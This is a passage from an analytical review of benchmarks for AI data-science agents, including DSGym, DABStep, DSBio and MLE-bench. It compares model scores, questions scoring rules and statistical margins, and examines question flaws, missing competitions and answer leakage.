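The code for this is fairly simple, and most of the difficulty is in the manual. For example, the manual might state that a fee rule with an empty card-brand field applies to every brand. An ordinary database query for one brand would skip that rule, and the agent would report a plausible total that is too low. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* used 332 of the hard questions, 294 of which concern fees. A score on DABStep's hard questions therefore depends largely on whether the agent applied one set of fee rules correctly.

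DSGym scores all these answers by exact match, with a small tolerance for rounding differences in numbers. This takes few resources, and two laboratories will give the same answer the same score. But the scoring ignores how the agent reached its answer, so an agent can pass with a faulty method or get no credit for a long, sensible analysis with a single mistake at the end.

### The scores of January 2026

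The table shows each model's percentage accuracy, as reported in the DSGym paper. The words in brackets are reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it replies.

| Model | DAEval | QRData | DABStep, easy | DABStep, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.71 | 61.35 | 83.33 | 37.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.91 | 59.06 | 81.94 | 31.75 |
| Kimi K2 | 92.82 | 63.68 | 77.78 | 28.84 |
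| GPT-5 (medium) | 89.50 | 61.75 | 75.00 | 28.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.32 | 57.37 | 76.39 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.08 | 54.18 | 73.61 | 17.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 90.61 | 54.72 | 75.00 | 14.29 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 89.50 | 60.16 | 73.61 | 13.23 |
| GPT-5.1 (none) | 87.85 | 58.96 | 70.83 | 11.90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.53 | 47.95 | 70.83 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4o | 92.26 | 60.24 | 73.61 | 7.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.47 | 45.27 | 58.33 | 2.90 |

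All the large models scored between 82% and 93% on DAEval. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the second-best score, so DAEval could no longer distinguish a strong model from an old one. It still showed a clear gap between the large models and the small Qwen3-4B.

The large models' scores varied much more on DABStep's hard questions, from 7.41% for GPT-4o to 37.04% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o nearly led on DAEval but came last here, so skill at short calculations is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model can follow a long manual.

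GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5 and ran at a higher reasoning setting, but it answered only 50 of the 378 hard DABStep questions correctly, compared with 107 for GPT-5. The gap is about 15 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error for GPT-5's score of 28% is about 4.5 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

That margin is too narrow for DABStep, however. The benchmark multiplies a smaller set of core questions by changing the merchant, card scheme, month or threshold, so how a model reads one fee rule can determine whether it passes or fails a whole family of questions. The 378 questions therefore provide less information than 378 unrelated ones would. A few repeated misreadings could account for much of GPT-5.1's low score, but confirming that would require checking its trajectories.

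### DABStep in late 2026

Scores published in autumn 2026 range from about 1% to 95%, depending mostly on how closely the developers tailored their agent to this kind of question.

General-purpose agents score at the lower end. According to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, the credible named entries on DABStep's public leaderboard cluster at 20–26% on the hard questions. Adyen's own entry with GPT-5.4 scores 22.2%, less than the older GPT-5 scored in DSGym, but the scaffolds differ, so this isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 is the weaker model. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports 20.1% for DA-Agent and 1.1% for Data Interpreter, both existing agents. The paper's own system checks intermediate results while it runs, and turning those checks off hurt its performance more on DABStep than on the other two benchmarks compared. This makes sense for calculations in which an early mistake carries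 through to every later step.

More elaborate systems do better. *Data Agents* (2026) reports that its own system, DATAAGENT, scored 94.44% on the easy questions and 50.79% on the hard ones. DS-PlaVer, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, came second on the hard questions with 45.24%.

The highest score, 286 of 300 DABStep questions correct (95%), comes from *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026). It started with an agent built with software from the data company Snowflake, and an automatic process repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and tools to do well on DABStep. The most important change was probably to one tool, which grew from a 5-kilobyte database procedure into a 53-kilobyte Python program with 14 modes. The agent used to answer fee questions by adding up many separate fees itself, and now it gets the total from a single call to this program.

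This result shows that the questions can be answered once a person or program has turned the fee rules into correct code, but not how well the agent would handle another company's manual. The process also selected the agent using questions from the same pool, so 95% is closer to a training score than to a test score.

A high score could also come from knowing the answers in advance. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* recovered the answers to 59 hard questions from public sources. Adyen and Hugging Face are preparing a second version of the benchmark and, according to their *DABStep Leaderboard*, have stopped checking new entries for the first. DSGym's scores can still be used to compare models in one simple scaffold, but they don't show that 37% is the limit of what agents can do on these questions.

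### How experts wrote the DSBio questions

DSBio's authors chose biology papers with public datasets small enough to load and analyse in a container, then wrote questions in two ways.

Some questions require the agent to reproduce a finding from the paper, either a firm claim or a number. The agent had to be able to answer these from the dataset alone, without looking at a figure, and the answer had to be a definite number or fact. For other questions, specialists explored the dataset in a notebook and devised new analyses. They favoured questions that require statistical modelling or several datasets, and avoided those that a ready-made biology package could answer in one command. Another advantage of the new questions is that no model can have read their answers in the paper.

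The expert who wrote each question also wrote a reference notebook with a full solution. A second expert then answered the question independently, and the team compared the two answers. If they differed, or if the question was too easy, the team either discarded the question or revised it and repeated the review until the experts agreed.

The text of the DSGym paper mentions eight source papers for the collection, but its table lists seven, which supply 13, 13, 21, 9, 12, 12 and 10 questions. These add up to the full 90 questions in the final set, so an eighth paper, if there was one, contributed none.

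The large models' scores also do not fit the stated split by field of 56 single-cell, 21 genetics and 13 spatial questions. Their percentages for spatial transcriptomics are 18.18, 36.36, 45.45 and 54.55, which are 2, 4, 5 and 6 out of 11. Their single-cell percentages fit 58 questions; for example, 44.83% is 26 out of 58. Two spatial questions may have been counted as single-cell ones when the scores were calculated, which would not change the overall results.

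### A question with the answer 19

One DSBio question concerns genes in endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. It asks for groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together from cell to cell, called co-expression modules, and wants the number of genes in the largest. The reference answer is 19. An agent could work it out like this:

1. Load the dataset and keep only the endothelial cells.
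2. Measure how much each gene's activity varies between cells, and keep the 500 most variable genes.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation *r* for every pair of these genes. There are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs.
4. Turn each correlation into a distance, usually 1 − *r*, so that genes that behave alike are close together.
5. Start with every gene in a group of its own and keep merging the two closest groups. The record of these merges is a tree, called a dendrogram.
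6. Cut the tree at height 0.7, as the question instructs, which undoes every merge at a greater distance. The groups that remain are the modules.

The question specifies the type of correlation, the number of genes and the height of the cut, but not how to measure the distance between two groups, which can change the answer. Suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B and C also 0.5, and A and C only 0.2. The distances are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. After A and B merge, the single linkage method uses C's distance to the nearest member, 0.5, so C joins and the module has three genes. Complete linkage uses the distance to the farthest member, 0.8, which is above the cut, so C stays out and the largest module has two genes.

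Both methods are standard. An analyst must also decide whether to rescale the gene counts before ranking genes by how much they vary. The two experts evidently made choices that gave 19, but colleagues often share habits they don't think to write down. An agent that makes different choices could do a sound analysis, get a different number and receive no credit.

Some DSBio questions need less precise results. In one genetics question, the answer is a fraction and the options are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so a random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

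### The DSBio scores

The counts below follow from the percentages in the DSGym paper, using the 58/21/11 split.

| Model | Single-cell (58) | Genetics (21) | Spatial (11) | All 90 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 26 | 9 | 4 | 39 | 43.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 7 | 5 | 38 | 42.22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 40.00% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 25 | 6 | 4 | 35 | 38.89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24 | 9 | 2 | 35 | 38.89% |
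| GPT-5.1 (none) | 21 | 7 | 6 | 34 | 37.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 33 | 36.67% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21 | 6 | 4 | 31 | 34.44% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 33.33% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 20 | 7 | 2 | 29 | 32.22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | 3 | 4 | 23 | 25.56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6.67% |

Kimi K2 is first, but 90 questions are too few to establish the order at the top. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

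1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Kimi K2's score of 43.3% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.433 × 0.567/90), or about 10 percentage points. On another 90 questions of the same kind, it could plausibly have scored anywhere from 33% to 54%. The true margin is probably wider, because the questions come from only seven papers and those about the same dataset can share pitfalls.

All the models answered the same questions, so two models can be compared more precisely by counting only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Kimi K2 beat GPT-5.1 at high effort by four questions. The evidence for Kimi K2 is strongest if it correctly answered everything GPT-5.1 did plus four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four would be equally likely to have gone to either model, and the same model would get all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. For a lead of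 five the probability is 6.25%, and only with a lead of six does it drop below the customary 5%. The evidence is weaker if GPT-5.1 also got some questions right that Kimi K2 got wrong. Kimi K2 leads each of the next five entries in the table by five questions or fewer, so none of those leads is statistically significant, whichever questions the models got right.

Larger differences are more trustworthy. The large models are clearly better than Qwen3-4B, and GPT-OSS-120B is very probably worse than the leaders. GPT-4o answered only one of the 21 genetics questions correctly, which also looks like more than bad luck. A model with its overall accuracy of one in three would do that badly only about once in 400 tries. The spatial transcriptomics scores mean very little because each question is worth nine points.

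The DSGym paper concludes from low DSBio scores that leading models have a persistent gap in scientific work. The scores alone do not show that the science is what makes the questions difficult. Every model in the table did better on DSBio than on DABStep's hard questions, which are about payment fees. DSBio questions are also harder than DAEval's because they involve longer analyses, bigger files and more unstated choices. To measure the effect of the subject itself, researchers would need general questions of similar length and complexity.

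### Newer models on other bioinformatics benchmarks

DSGym's comparison ends with GPT-5.1, but results for 2026 models on several other benchmarks suggest that DSBio's scores are out of date.

Early scores on BixBench were also low. Its questions ask agents to explore biological datasets and interpret the results over many steps. When FutureHouse tested it in March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% correctly and GPT-4o 9%. Other researchers later removed or rewrote ambiguous questions to make a smaller set, BixBench-Verified-50. In 2026, *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reported near-perfect scores on this set for agents with added instructions for particular kinds of analysis. Scores rose because both the models and the questions improved, since flawed questions had caused some of the original failures. DSBio may also contain flawed questions, in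 which case even an excellent agent would score noticeably below 100%.

Recent models also do well on longer puzzles. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench removes labels, such as where a sample came from, from real biological data, and the agent has to recover them by analysis. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranked 30 models on this benchmark as of 5 November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.11%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.26%. Agents had up to four hours and 200 turns and could consult biological databases, and another language model marked their answers.

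The ranking of the top models is again uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 56 wrong attempts out of 270, or 90 questions with three runs each. DSBio also has 90 questions, which gives a margin of error of about eight points at a score of 80%. Repeated runs even out a model's inconsistency but don't make the questions more representative.

BixBench3 is much more demanding because an agent has to carry out the computing for an entire published study. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes 20 such tasks, which average 67 gigabytes of raw data each. The agent receives a research objective and an outline of the methods, and must produce between 4 and 14 result files, such as a table of genes that differ between two conditions. A program compares these with the files from the original study. In the first tests, an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

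| Model | BixBench3 score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.515 | $65.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | $15.34 |

These scores, from the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), mean that the best agents reproduce about half of a study's results. In the first round of tests in August, the average score across all models fell from 0.30 for files that came straight from the raw data to 0.24 for files that needed three or more stages of analysis. The decline is smaller than one might expect if every stage added new mistakes, and many agents failed early, before the later stages could matter.

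Problems that require judgment remain harder. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the benchmark's questions, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode. GPT-5 had scored below 5% on the original GeneBench. In single-cell analysis, LatchBio's *scBench Updates* attributes much of Claude Opus 4.7's improvement to choosing quality thresholds that suit the laboratory equipment. Even the newer models sometimes treated individual cells as independent samples. If three patients each provide 1,000 cells, a study of patients has a sample size of three, and a test that uses 3,000 instead will find "significant" differences almost everywhere.

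Newer models would therefore probably score considerably higher than 43% on DSBio. How much higher is hard to guess, because the scaffolds, time limits and marking rules of these benchmarks all differ from DSGym's.

### What a single fixed answer leaves out

DSGym uses questions with definite answers so that results are reproducible, and acknowledges that this narrows its scope. Besides charts, it leaves out exploratory work and questions with several valid interpretations, which make up much of an analyst's ordinary work. For example, a manager who asks why sales fell wants an explanation with evidence, and two good analysts might write quite different reports.

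*DSAEval* (2026) tests work like this with 641 problems based on 285 datasets. Language models drafted 2,421 questions and reference solutions from textbooks and popular Kaggle notebooks, of which 641 were kept. The agent answers a series of connected questions about a dataset, can see the charts it draws, and submits its notebook with a written report. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, then grade the work, with reasoning and code counting for 30% each and the final result for 40%. The judges may accept a method that differs from the reference if it is equally good or better, so the grade on a question like the one about gene modules would not have to depend on an unstated choice.

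Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of 13 models with 8.164 points, followed by MiMo-V2-Pro with 7.912 and GPT-5.2 with 7.713. Scores were lowest on tasks with images and text. Letting models see their charts raised scores in all 12 comparisons, by 2% to 11%, although several gains were small enough to be due to chance. DSGym's agents receive only text, so its scores may slightly understate what the same models could do.

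The judges are the weak point of this approach. Three doctoral students marked all 641 answers from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and their overall scores had a correlation of 0.872 with the judges' average. This agreement is good but probably a little overstated, because the authors also used the students' marks to choose the judges, dropping a third judge, Doubao-Seed-1.8, whose marks were far from the students'. The two remaining judges still differed by a whole point on a typical answer, more than twice the gap between first and third place. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of this noise, but not a shared preference for, say, polished writing. DSGym scores don't have this problem because an answer such as 19 is either right or wrong.

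### Checking charts and desktop work

A program can also check parts of a chart. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 275 tasks on a simulated desktop computer with a code editor, notebooks and a web browser. In one task, the agent gets a table of mobile phones and must calculate battery power times talk time divided by weight, save a bar chart of the averages for each group of phones, and name the group with the highest value. For charts, the program checks for labelled axes, a title, a legend and the right data in the right place. A language model also judges how the chart looks, but only about a tenth of all tasks use such a judge.

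Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.70% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 29.81%. None of the open-weight agents completed more than 1%. Three people with relevant training averaged 85.09% on the same tasks. On the visualization tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.42% and the people scored 78.79%.

The *DSAgentBench* scores depend on both data analysis and the ability to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard from screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked first in *DSAEval*, completed only 9.21% of the tasks. Given its *DSAEval* result, most of its failures probably came from operating the desktop. Raising the limit of 15 actions per task to 50 improved GPT-4o's result only from 24.54% to 25.81%. The scores are a poor guide for an agent that can simply run code, as in DSGym, but are more relevant to somebody who wants an agent to operate an office computer.

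### When the data cannot give an answer

Every DSGym question has an answer, so an agent never gains by admitting that the data are insufficient. Real datasets are often insufficient, and Vals AI found that when models failed on BioMysteryBench, they overwhelmingly gave a confident wrong answer instead of expressing doubt.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes questions for which the correct answer can be "this cannot be determined." It generates an artificial world from a set of equations, so the true causes are known, and gives the agent a story and a table of data from that world. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and researchers want to know how much irrigation adds to soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both whether a farmer irrigates and how much the soil erodes, but nobody has measured it. Comparing irrigated and dry fields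 would therefore mix the effect of irrigation with that of the soil. The agent must work out whether the remaining data can separate the two effects, and decline to give an estimate if they can't.

If an estimate is possible, the score depends on its distance from the true value, so analysts who use different defensible methods can all score well. If the true effect is 5, estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 both earn nearly full marks. Some tasks also ask for a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100.

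Leban and colleagues tested 12 models on two exams, running each exam three times. On the realistic exam of 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and answered 96.1% of the right-or-wrong questions correctly. On the harder exam of 200 tasks, which had much noisier measurements, it still led on those questions with 90.4%, but it came fourth overall because its intervals were poor. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came first overall. With a single accuracy figure of the kind DSGym reports, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first on both exams, and its poor intervals would not have shown.

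Even models that correctly handled nearly all the answerable questions recognised only about half of the unanswerable ones, where they should have declined to answer. The models' 95% intervals also contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow.

The models also differed in how consistently they answered across repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.1% of the realistic exam's right-or-wrong questions correctly in all three runs, while GLM 5.3 answered 82.4% correctly at least once but only 64.7% every time. Someone who runs an analysis once needs a model that gets it right every time, and DSGym's single scores cannot show this consistency.

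## Testing agents on Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of a single fixed answer because any improvement in the predictions raises the score. DSGym uses the competitions in MLE-bench Lite and those in DSPredict, which DSGym's researchers collected.

### How the researchers chose the competitions

The researchers wrote a program that downloads finished competitions from Kaggle, with their descriptions and data files. They limited the search to competitions that closed in 2017 or later and still accepted submissions, which gave them 276. They then applied these rules:

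- entrants submit their predictions as a CSV file
- the data take up less than 15 gigabytes
- the task is a machine learning problem that needs real engineering, so puzzles and contests for the shortest code are out
- the competition has a working leaderboard
- the description makes the goal, the data and the scoring clear
- the competition has little overlap with MLE-bench Lite

That left 92 competitions, 38 in the easy split and 54 in the hard one. Because the process is automatic, the researchers can keep adding competitions as they close, which helps protect the benchmark against models trained on solutions to older ones.

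### Scoring against the human leaderboard

Kaggle divides the hidden answers of a competition into two parts. While the competition runs, a public leaderboard shows each team's score on the first part. The private leaderboard scores teams on the second part and determines the final ranking.

Many Kaggle competitions accept submissions after the deadline. Kaggle scores these against the same hidden answers but does not change the final ranking. DSGym used late submissions to get an official private score for each agent, then worked out where that score would have placed on the leaderboard.

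They report four measures:

- the valid submission rate, which is the share of competitions in which the agent produces a file with the right name, columns and number of rows
- the above-median rate, which is the share in which it beats the median score on the leaderboard
- the percentile, which is the percentage of other submissions that it beats
- the medal rate, which is the share in which its score would have earned a medal

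The rank needed for a medal depends on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one for every 500 teams |

In one of the hard competitions, the agent has to forecast daily traffic to Wikipedia pages. It gets 145,063 series of past page views and has to predict 62 days for each, or 8,993,906 numbers in all. The score is a percentage error called SMAPE. If a page gets 100 views and the forecast was 150, the error is the difference (50) divided by the average of the two numbers (125), which is 0.40.

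GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort tried several simple rules on past data. The best rule predicted each page's median over the last 30 days and had an error of 0.404. The submission was valid and its percentile was 51.33, so the run counts as above the median. In a field of 1,000 teams, that would be about 487th place. A bronze medal would require 100th place, silver 50th and gold 12th.

Comparing the agents with people isn't entirely fair to either side. Human teams often have weeks or months, and many competitions let them check up to five submissions a day against the public leaderboard. DSGym's agents had ten hours and saw no official score, but they could use methods and software that did not exist when people entered the older competitions.

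### The scores of January 2026

The table gives the main results from the DSGym paper as percentages, except for the last column, which is the average percentile.

| Model | Lite: medal | Hard: valid | Hard: medal | Hard: above median | Easy: valid | Easy: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 22.7 | 85.7 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 100 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 22.7 | 81.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 91.7 | 55.7 |
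| GPT-5.1 (none) | 13.6 | 69.0 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 97.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 9.1 | 52.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | 71.4 | 0 | 4.8 | 100 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.6 | 85.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 100 | 44.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.6 | 69.0 | 0 | 0 | 97.2 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.6 | 64.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 97.2 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 9.1 | 66.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 86.5 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.6 | 76.2 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 86.8 | 30.9 |
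| Qwen3-4B | 4.6 | 40.5 | 0 | 0 | 67.6 | 28.2 |

On the easy competitions, most large models nearly always produced a valid submission and ranked near the middle of the leaderboard. On the hard ones, they usually produced a valid submission but seldom beat the median. Kimi K2, which came first on DSBio, did not beat the median in any hard competition.

Together AI summarized the results as "high reliability, low competitiveness", citing valid submission rates above 85% for models like GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models exceeded 85% on the easy competitions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 71.4% on the hard ones.

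The three GPT-5.1 rows differ only in reasoning effort. Going from no reasoning to high effort raised the model's average percentile on the easy competitions from 45.7 to 60.4, and its above-median rate there from 41.7% to 75%. On MLE-bench Lite, it beat the median in 10 competitions, up from 5. On DABStep's fee questions, high effort gained only about one point. A plausible reason is that a model can keep improving its predictions with more thought, but if it has misread a fee rule, it may just apply the wrong rule more carefully.

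The evidence from the hard competitions is weaker. GPT-5.1 had the same medal rate at medium and high effort, and it beat the median less often at medium effort than with no reasoning. Together AI also concluded from GPT-5.1's lead that persistence currently matters more than "raw parameter count". The three GPT-5.1 rows can't support this conclusion, because the model presumably has the same number of parameters in all of them, and OpenAI doesn't publish that number.

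### The missing competitions

The published scores for the hard split seem to leave out 12 of its 54 competitions. GPT-5.1's medal rate at high effort is 4.8%, but 2 medals in 54 competitions would be 3.7% and 3 would be 5.6%. With a total of 42, all the percentages in its row match whole numbers: 36 valid files (85.7%), 2 medals (4.8%), and 6 results above the median (14.3%). Nearly all the other figures for the hard split also match whole numbers out of 42.

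Two figures in the above-median column are exceptions. GPT-5.1 without reasoning has 10.3%, which could be 3 out of its 29 valid files. If so, the researchers divided by valid files in this one case, and dividing by all 42 competitions as usual would give 7.1%. Medium effort would then no longer look worse than no reasoning. But 10.3% could also be 4 out of 39. Qwen3-Coder's 5.9% fits 2 out of 34, which matches neither the 42 competitions nor its 28 valid files.

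The totals also vary on the easy split. Most large models' scores are consistent with a total of 36 competitions, DeepSeek-V3.1's with the full 38, and some of Qwen3-Coder's and Qwen3-4B's with 37.

Neither the DSGym paper nor Together AI's announcement mentions these smaller totals. Kaggle may have stopped accepting submissions for some competitions, or some runs may have failed for reasons unrelated to the model. If the missing competitions were the ones with the largest datasets, the remaining ones would be easier than the full list.

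Other researchers count missing results as failures. *Praxist* (2026), a paper on an agent for machine learning research, includes competitions without a final score in the total and counts them as no medal. GPT-5.1's medal rate is low under either rule. Under this one, it would win medals in 3.7% of the 54 hard competitions and score above the median in 11.1%.

Another problem is that the average percentiles almost certainly leave out runs that didn't produce a valid file. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model in the paper, produced valid files in only 35.1% of the easy competitions and never beat the median, but its average percentile was 17.5. If failed runs counted as zero, its valid files would need to average 49.9 (17.5 / 0.351), which is almost impossible when none of them was above the median.

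The averages exclude failed runs, which favors models that fail often. GPT-5 has the third-best average in the table, 53.5, but a quarter of its runs produced no valid file. Counting those runs as zero would lower its average to about 40 and put it eighth.

### How reliable the medal rates are

GPT-5.1's two medals in 42 competitions are too few to estimate its medal rate precisely, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won one fewer medal than Claude Sonnet 4, which is too small a difference to show which is better at winning them. The table gives much better support for the general finding that models rarely won medals in this setup, with nine medals in 462 attempts (1.9%) across all 11 rows.

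Medal rates can favor the weaker agent, as *MLE-World* (2026) shows. In its tests on 17 competitions, a basic agent won gold in 11.8% of runs and a modified one in 5.9%, but the modified agent produced valid files more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and its average percentile was 10.4 points higher. One competition accounted for more than half of all the golds, and nine produced no medals. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on percentiles. DSGym reports percentiles only for the easy split, although they would be more useful on the hard one, where an agent could rise from the 10th percentile to the 45th without improving its medal rate or above-median rate.

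### How hard the Hard competitions are

The researchers put the Playground competitions and two well-known exercises in the easy split and everything else in the hard one without measuring difficulty, and some of the results are odd.

At least five of the 54 hard competitions are exercises that Kaggle offers to beginners. They include recognizing handwritten digits (digit-recognizer), predicting which passengers vanished from a fictional spaceship (spaceship-titanic) and identifying tweets about real disasters (nlp-getting-started). Another, home-data-for-ml-course, is a house price competition for people taking Kaggle's introductory course. It uses the same houses as the one in the easy split, so DSPredict includes the same problem as both Easy and Hard.

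Many of the others deserve the label. One involves predicting the position and orientation of every car in a street photograph, and another involves predicting the properties of molecules. At best, GPT-5.1 scored above the median in six competitions, and the published tables do not identify which six. If most of those six were beginners' exercises, its success rate on the harder competitions would be below 14.3%.

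Six more of the hard competitions involve forecasting games in past American college basketball tournaments. Human entrants had to submit before the games took place. A model released in 2025 may have been trained on the results of the 2018 tournament, so it could do well without forecasting.

### How new they are

The DSGym paper argues that DSPredict-Hard reduces the risk of leaks because its competitions are newer than those in MLE-bench Lite, with "the oldest from 2017 and several from 2024–2025". But the handwritten digits exercise has been open since 2012. By Kaggle's dates, about 33 of the 54 competitions opened between 2017 and 2019, and only three are from 2024 or 2025. The easy split is newer, since all 36 of its Playground competitions date from 2023 or later.

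A competition is safe from memorization only if it ended after the developers collected the model's training data, so being newer than MLE-bench Lite is not enough. Winners of the 2017–2019 competitions had been publishing their methods and code for years before developers trained the models in this comparison.

Still, leaks are unlikely to explain the January results, because they would raise scores, and scores on the hard competitions are very low. Leaks are a bigger concern for future models. If a model wins medals in half of these competitions, researchers will need to find out how much of that success came from memorization.

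### MLE-bench and its first results

OpenAI's researchers faced the same questions when they created MLE-bench, which is the main point of comparison for DSPredict. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, started with 5,673 completed competitions. They excluded those organised by ordinary Kaggle users, reviewed the remaining 586 by hand, and chose 75. They rated a competition's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need for a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models:

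- Low, under 2 hours (22 competitions)
- Medium, 2 to 10 hours (38 competitions)
- High, more than 10 hours (15 competitions)

The 22 Low competitions make up MLE-bench Lite.

Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth. Anyone can then score an agent on their own computer, but the test set differs slightly from the one used to rank people on the leaderboard.

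Making new test sets also introduced mistakes. OpenAI's *mle bench*, the public code and leaderboard for the benchmark, lists a speech recognition competition with the same speakers in both the training and test data, and a chemistry competition with some test molecules missing from a file. DSPredict-Hard includes both competitions but avoids these faults by using Kaggle's original tests.

DSGym inherits the faults of MLE-bench Lite, five of whose 22 competitions are on OpenAI's list of known issues. In one, agents predict whether someone who asks for a free pizza on Reddit will get it, and the data include the username of the person who gave the pizza. An agent that notices this can make perfect predictions. OpenAI thinks the competition should be dropped, which would remove 4.5 percentage points from the score of any agent that won a medal in it. In three others, the top scores are so close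 to the median that tiny differences decide who gets a medal.

The first tests in 2024 gave each agent 24 hours and a graphics processor. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning medals in 16.9% of the competitions with AIDE, a scaffold that keeps many candidate solutions and repeatedly improves the promising ones. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands and 0.8% with a third scaffold, MLAB. When o1-preview had eight attempts and only the best counted, its result doubled to 34.1%.

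Chan and colleagues also looked for signs that the models were remembering solutions. When they rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions to hide their origins, GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. GPT-4o also did no better in competitions whose web pages and winning solutions its base model seemed to know well. However, GPT-4's base model could continue the Titanic data from memory after seeing the first few rows. The tests suggest that remembering solutions did little to raise GPT-4o's scores, but later models may remember more and make better use of it.

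### From 17% to 79% in 17 months

Medal rates on MLE-bench have risen quickly. The first five rows come from OpenAI's leaderboard, and the last comes from *Cobra Agent*, Dalpha's page about its own system.

| Date | Agent | Main model | Lite | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
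| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 24.4% | 29.3% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
| March 2026 | Cobra Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 62.2% | 79.1% |

PiEvolve won medals in 40% of the competitions that would take an experienced engineer more than ten hours. This result is dated 5 January 2026, more than two weeks before the DSGym paper appeared.

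The GPT-5 row is the most useful because it allows a direct comparison with DSGym's table. On MLE-bench Lite, GPT-5 won medals in 68.2% of attempts with R&D-Agent and 9.1% in DSGym, or about 15 of the 22 competitions compared with 2. The time limits were similar, at 12 and 10 hours. R&D-Agent proposes ideas and checks them several times before it builds anything, while DSGym's agent follows one line of work and can stop at any time. The hardware and GPT-5's settings may also have differed, but with a gap this large, the scaffold is the most likely main cause.

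DSGym's January finding therefore holds for models in a simple scaffold, but it understated what AI agents could already do in Kaggle competitions. The same models would probably have won more medals on DSPredict-Hard with a scaffold like R&D-Agent, and current models would probably win even more. It is hard to predict how many more, because the two benchmarks use different competitions and test data.

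Some of the highest MLE-bench scores do come from more favourable conditions than a single fresh attempt:

- *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions, 22 of them gold, but counts a competition if any of three runs won a medal. After four hours, the total was 35.
- *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) presents an agent that saves what it learns for later tasks. It reached 77.3% on MLE-bench Lite after several rounds of this and 40.9% when it started without any saved skills.
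- *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a system whose developers could see its grades and make changes between rounds.

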